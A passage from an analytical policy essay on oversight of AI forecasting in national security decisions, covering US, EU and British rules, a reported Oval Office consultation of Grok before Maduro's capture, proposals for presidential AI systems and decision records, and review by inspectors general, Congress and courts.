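| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties still to come | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
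| British defence policy JSP 936 (November 2024) | In force | Covers the armed forces and defence ministry, not the whole council |

The first of these came closest to what a forecasting office needs. The framework treated an AI use as "high-impact" if officials relied mainly on its output for decisions that could create serious risks to security or rights. For those uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions, train its operators and make a person clearly accountable. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the requirements, but had to record the waiver. The framework presumably lapsed when the Trump administration revoked the memorandum, though agencies may have kept some of its practices in their own rules.

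By contrast, the Pentagon's January strategy sets up a board that can waive internal requirements that slow AI projects, and it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems. That isn't a fair judgment about a chatbot used to identify a ship's cargo, though it may be about software for ordering spare parts.

The older directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it has senior officials review many such weapons before the Pentagon builds or fields them. If the boarding of the Chinese ship had gone ahead, the troops would have fully complied with this rule, because people would have made every decision. Erskine and Miller argue that scholars and governments have concentrated on weapons and targeting and neglected systems that inform the decision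 to go to war, and the list of rules supports their claim. The same product can also do both jobs. The Pentagon's head of AI said in June 2026 that the department had used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to help deploy forces and select targets in the war with Iran, according to Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat pe*, a Romanian report drawing on the Spanish news agency EFE.

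Civilian agencies have more detailed obligations. Under M-25-21, they are to adopt AI faster, but they must also test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer affected people a way to appeal. Caputo counts 3,611 uses of AI in the agencies' 2025 inventory, and the agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact. No comparable public list exists for the national security side, so Congress and the public can't say how many forecasting systems there are.

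The European exclusion depends on what a system is used for, not on who owns it. If an interior ministry bought a tool for intelligence work and then used it to decide asylum claims, the ordinary rules would apply to the second use. In Britain, JSP 936 requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for their use of AI. A 2024 study by the Alan Turing Institute for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, went further, proposing formal accreditation for AI systems used in intelligence assessment and training for the officials who read the results. The proposal is not binding, but it would suit the Joint Intelligence Committee well.

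Caputo makes three proposals for civilian agencies that a council could borrow. Each AI system would have a dossier covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A significant change to the model would require a new review. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its system to a set standard. Shadow-trial results would belong in the dossier. The third proposal needs more caution, because an audit can show that a system is usually reliable without showing that an official had good reason to rely on it for one particular ship.

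### Leaders who consult a chatbot

None of these rules would have applied to a conversation that reportedly took place in the Oval Office in December 2025. Cortellessa (2026) describes it in *What Trump Has Built*, a profile for Time magazine, and Goddard (2026) reproduces the passage in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*. During a private visit by Musk, Trump spent hours questioning Grok about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an unnamed official who was there, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and crowds celebrated. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

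One official's recollection is not enough to answer the question in Euronews' headline, *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026). Antena 3 notes that Time's account does not show the chatbot recommending the capture. Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats and may have made up his mind. The Daily Beast's headline, *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, therefore claims more than the evidence supports.

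The exchange is still a good example of a forecast from which a leader learns very little. In a country of well over 20 million people with an unpopular president, "many" were almost certain to celebrate. The answer included no probability, no deadline and nothing about who would govern afterwards. The Daily Beast points out that Venezuelans had still not had free elections by October 2026. A forecasting office would have asked how likely an election was within a year, or how likely the army was to split, and the answers might have been less encouraging.

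The setting was also poor. The owner of the company that made the chatbot was in the room, and asking about celebrations encourages an agreeable answer. If Trump was using an ordinary commercial service, he also revealed to its operator, a month in advance, that he was thinking about capturing a foreign leader.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, DiNapoli (2026) cites leaks of this kind as a reason presidents can't simply use commercial chatbots. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, expects presidents to have their own secure system instead. In his design, the president uses a single interface connected to separate AI agents, perhaps one for each department or each task, such as legal analysis or arguing the other side. If the briefing agent invented a fact, the error might then not spread to the other agents, and an auditor could see which agent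 produced which claim. This protection would be weaker if all the agents ran on the same underlying model.

Most present limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which, as DiNapoli notes, a president need not follow. He thinks the Presidential Records Act, the law on preserving White House documents, would cover some of a presidential system's prompts and answers. Congress could strengthen this protection by refusing to fund the system unless it kept prompts, outputs and logs. A president would probably claim executive privilege over these records, but that would only delay disclosure and wouldn't justify destroying them. The funding condition wouldn't cover a chatbot on a visitor's phone. In that case, a realistic rule is that whoever is present writes down the question and the answer, and sends the question to the forecasting office the same day.

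The constitutional limit on delegation is vaguer. The Justice Department's lawyers have held that a president can't delegate certain duties, such as deciding whether to sign a bill. DiNapoli asks whether a president who always did what a model advised would in effect be delegating. No court is likely to answer that, because an outsider can't tell whether the president deferred to the model or agreed with it.

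DiNapoli was replying to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who expects AI to extend a president's control further down the executive branch. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the transcript of a December 2025 conversation, Rozenshtein describes an "oracle" trained on the president's speeches and past decisions, which officials would have to consult before adopting a policy. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, doubts that it would work in a case like the second American strike on a boat in September 2025, when it was unclear what Trump would have wanted. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable and says the oracle would be more useful for routine decisions that no political appointee has time to watch.

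Goldsmith also asks what would happen to the learning that comes from deliberation, when departments bring facts that the president didn't know. Rozenshtein calls the need for deliberation an open empirical question. But a system that predicts a president's present opinion can't show how he would react to a fact he has never heard, such as two colonels moving their families abroad. An oracle would also give both officials and the president an excuse, because an official could say that the president's system had approved the policy, and the president could say that he had never seen it. If a White House builds an oracle, the oracle's approval shouldn't count as a presidential decision unless the president or a named deputy signs it.

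### A decision record

The best protection against such excuses is a short record that the accountable official signs before anyone knows the outcome. The example below continues the case of country X, where a forecast of a 15% chance of serious violence in the capital starts an evacuation of embassy families unless the secretary of state stops it in writing. The details are invented, and a real record would give names as well as titles.

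| Entry | Record of 3 June |
|---|---|
| Question for decision | Should the families of embassy staff in X come home now? |
| Forecast | 17% that political violence kills at least 100 people in the capital by 2 August. Daily average; system version and full log attached. |
| Agreed trigger | 15% |
| Accountable official | Secretary of state |
| Decision | Forecast overridden. Families stay for now. |
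| Probability the secretary used | 10% |
| Reason | The forecast rose from 10% to 17% on reports of armoured vehicles approaching the capital. The defence attaché watched them rehearse for the parade on 12 June. Without those reports, the system's forecast is still 10%. |
| Costs compared | Evacuating costs $6m. Waiting risks an average loss of 10% × $40m = $4m. |
| Dissent | The Pentagon's deputy puts the risk at 18% and would evacuate. A parade is also a convenient way to bring troops into the capital. |
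| Not yet checked | Whether the vehicles carry live ammunition |
| What would reverse the decision | Vehicles still in the capital on 14 June, or a forecast of 15% that does not depend on the convoy |
| Review | Secretary of state on 17 June; inspector general after 2 August |

The secretary has given a reason that a reviewer can check, whereas "I was not persuaded" would have left nothing to examine. A reviewer can also check the Pentagon deputy's figure. At 18%, the average loss from waiting would be $7.2 million, more than the cost of evacuating, so the two officials disagree about the evidence, not about how much the families' safety is worth.

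Software can fill in the forecast, the version and the log. The official should write the reason without a chatbot's help, because a fluent paragraph that they merely approved would not show whether they had thought about the decision. The whole page might take 15 minutes, which is reasonable for ordering an evacuation. For a minor step, such as requesting a satellite image, one line with a name and a reason would be enough.

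### Judging the decision afterwards

Suppose fighting in July kills 140 people in X's capital, including two members of embassy families. The secretary's decision will look terrible, but one outcome can't show whether the reasoning behind the decision was sound.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, participants read about decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate, along with the odds the surgeon had known. They rated the same decision as better thought out when the patient survived. Trump's admiration for Grok after the celebrations in Venezuela looks like the same error.

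To guard against hindsight bias, the inspector could first give the record to two reviewers who don't know what happened and have them write their assessment. They would check whether the attaché had been close enough to identify the vehicles, whether someone could have found out about the ammunition within the secretary's 48 hours, and whether the decision followed from the figures. No such reviewers exist for a famous disaster, so the record schedules an earlier review for 17 June, before anyone knows the result.

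Outcomes can show whether overrides improve forecasts once there are many of them. Every override produces two probabilities for the same question, the system's and the official's, and the office can compare their Brier scores. If the differences in score vary as much as they did in the shadow trial, the average difference over 100 overrides would have a margin of error of about 0.03. The office should report separately on officials who raised forecasts and those who lowered them, because wrongly lowering a forecast leaves people in danger, while wrongly raising one wastes money or provokes a rival. Some officials may also be good at spotting false alarms and bad at sensing danger. Where a precaution may have prevented the event, the office should leave the case out of the scores or mark it.

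Officials need to give a written reason whether they accept or override a forecast. If only overrides require paperwork, a tired official will accept. An unbroken run of acceptances should worry a reviewer. If 5% of a system's forecasts contain an error that a careful reader could find, the chance that 100 independent forecasts contain no such error is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so an official who has accepted 100 in a row has almost certainly missed at least one. The office can test whether officials catch errors by planting some, as airports do when their software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to check that screeners are paying attention. A planted error would have to stay within a training exercise or be disclosed before anyone acted on it.

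An official's decision to accept or override a prediction should not count as misconduct merely because it turned out badly. Officials who expect punishment for overriding predictions will follow them to protect themselves, and those who expect punishment for accepting them will ignore good warnings. Institutions should discipline officials for giving no reason, concealing evidence or failing to make a check that the rules required.

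### Who can see secret records

Inspectors general are the obvious reviewers in Washington because they hold security clearances and can demand documents, but their independence is limited. A defence secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, though he must then explain this to Congress. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. No inspector general covers the National Security Council's staff, so the State Department's inspector general could examine the evacuation decision but not the White House meeting that led to it.

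The Supreme Court has also made it harder to create an independent auditor in the executive branch. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which Caputo discusses, the court ruled in June 2026 that Congress could no longer protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president as it had for ninety years. An auditor of forecasting systems would probably be safer working for Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does, although intelligence agencies have often resisted giving that office access.

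Congress has a precedent in its law on covert action. During the Iran-contra affair, Reagan signed an approval for a CIA arms shipment that had already taken place, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later testified that he had destroyed the document. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring presidents to approve covert operations in writing and in advance, and to report them to the intelligence committees, though in exceptional cases the president can limit the report to eight congressional leaders. A similar law could require the president to tell the committees whenever an AI-generated prediction was a main reason for using force, and give them the decision record. Presidents might dispute what counts as a main reason, but the committees would at least know to ask about the role of predictions.

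A council can also make changes to its records detectable without showing the records to anyone. Software can compute a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from each signed record, and the code will no longer match if anyone changes a word. Every day, the council could send the numbered codes to an outside custodian, who would never learn what the records contained. Years later, an inspector could use the codes to confirm that a record was the original. A missing number would reveal a missing record, but neither check would help if officials wrote nothing down.

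British oversight relies more on Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can ask the agencies for secret material, though ministers can refuse. Ministers can also appoint special inquiries. The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war read Joint Intelligence Committee assessments and cabinet papers, and published much of this material, but it took seven years. A forecasting system would have gone through many versions in that time, so the office would have to preserve the old ones or at least their full logs.

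Courts are best placed to help when a prediction affects an identifiable person, such as someone put on a watch list. American judges can examine secret evidence in private. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can challenge it on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. The advocate could ask how often the system had been wrong about similar people, if the agency had kept its test results.

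Decisions to use force are harder to challenge in court. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, saying it made only medicines, and the government never publicly proved its claim. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, holding that judges could not second-guess a president's decision to attack. If troops boarded a ship because of a chatbot's mistake, a court would probably dismiss the owners' case too, and they would have to turn to Congress for an explanation.
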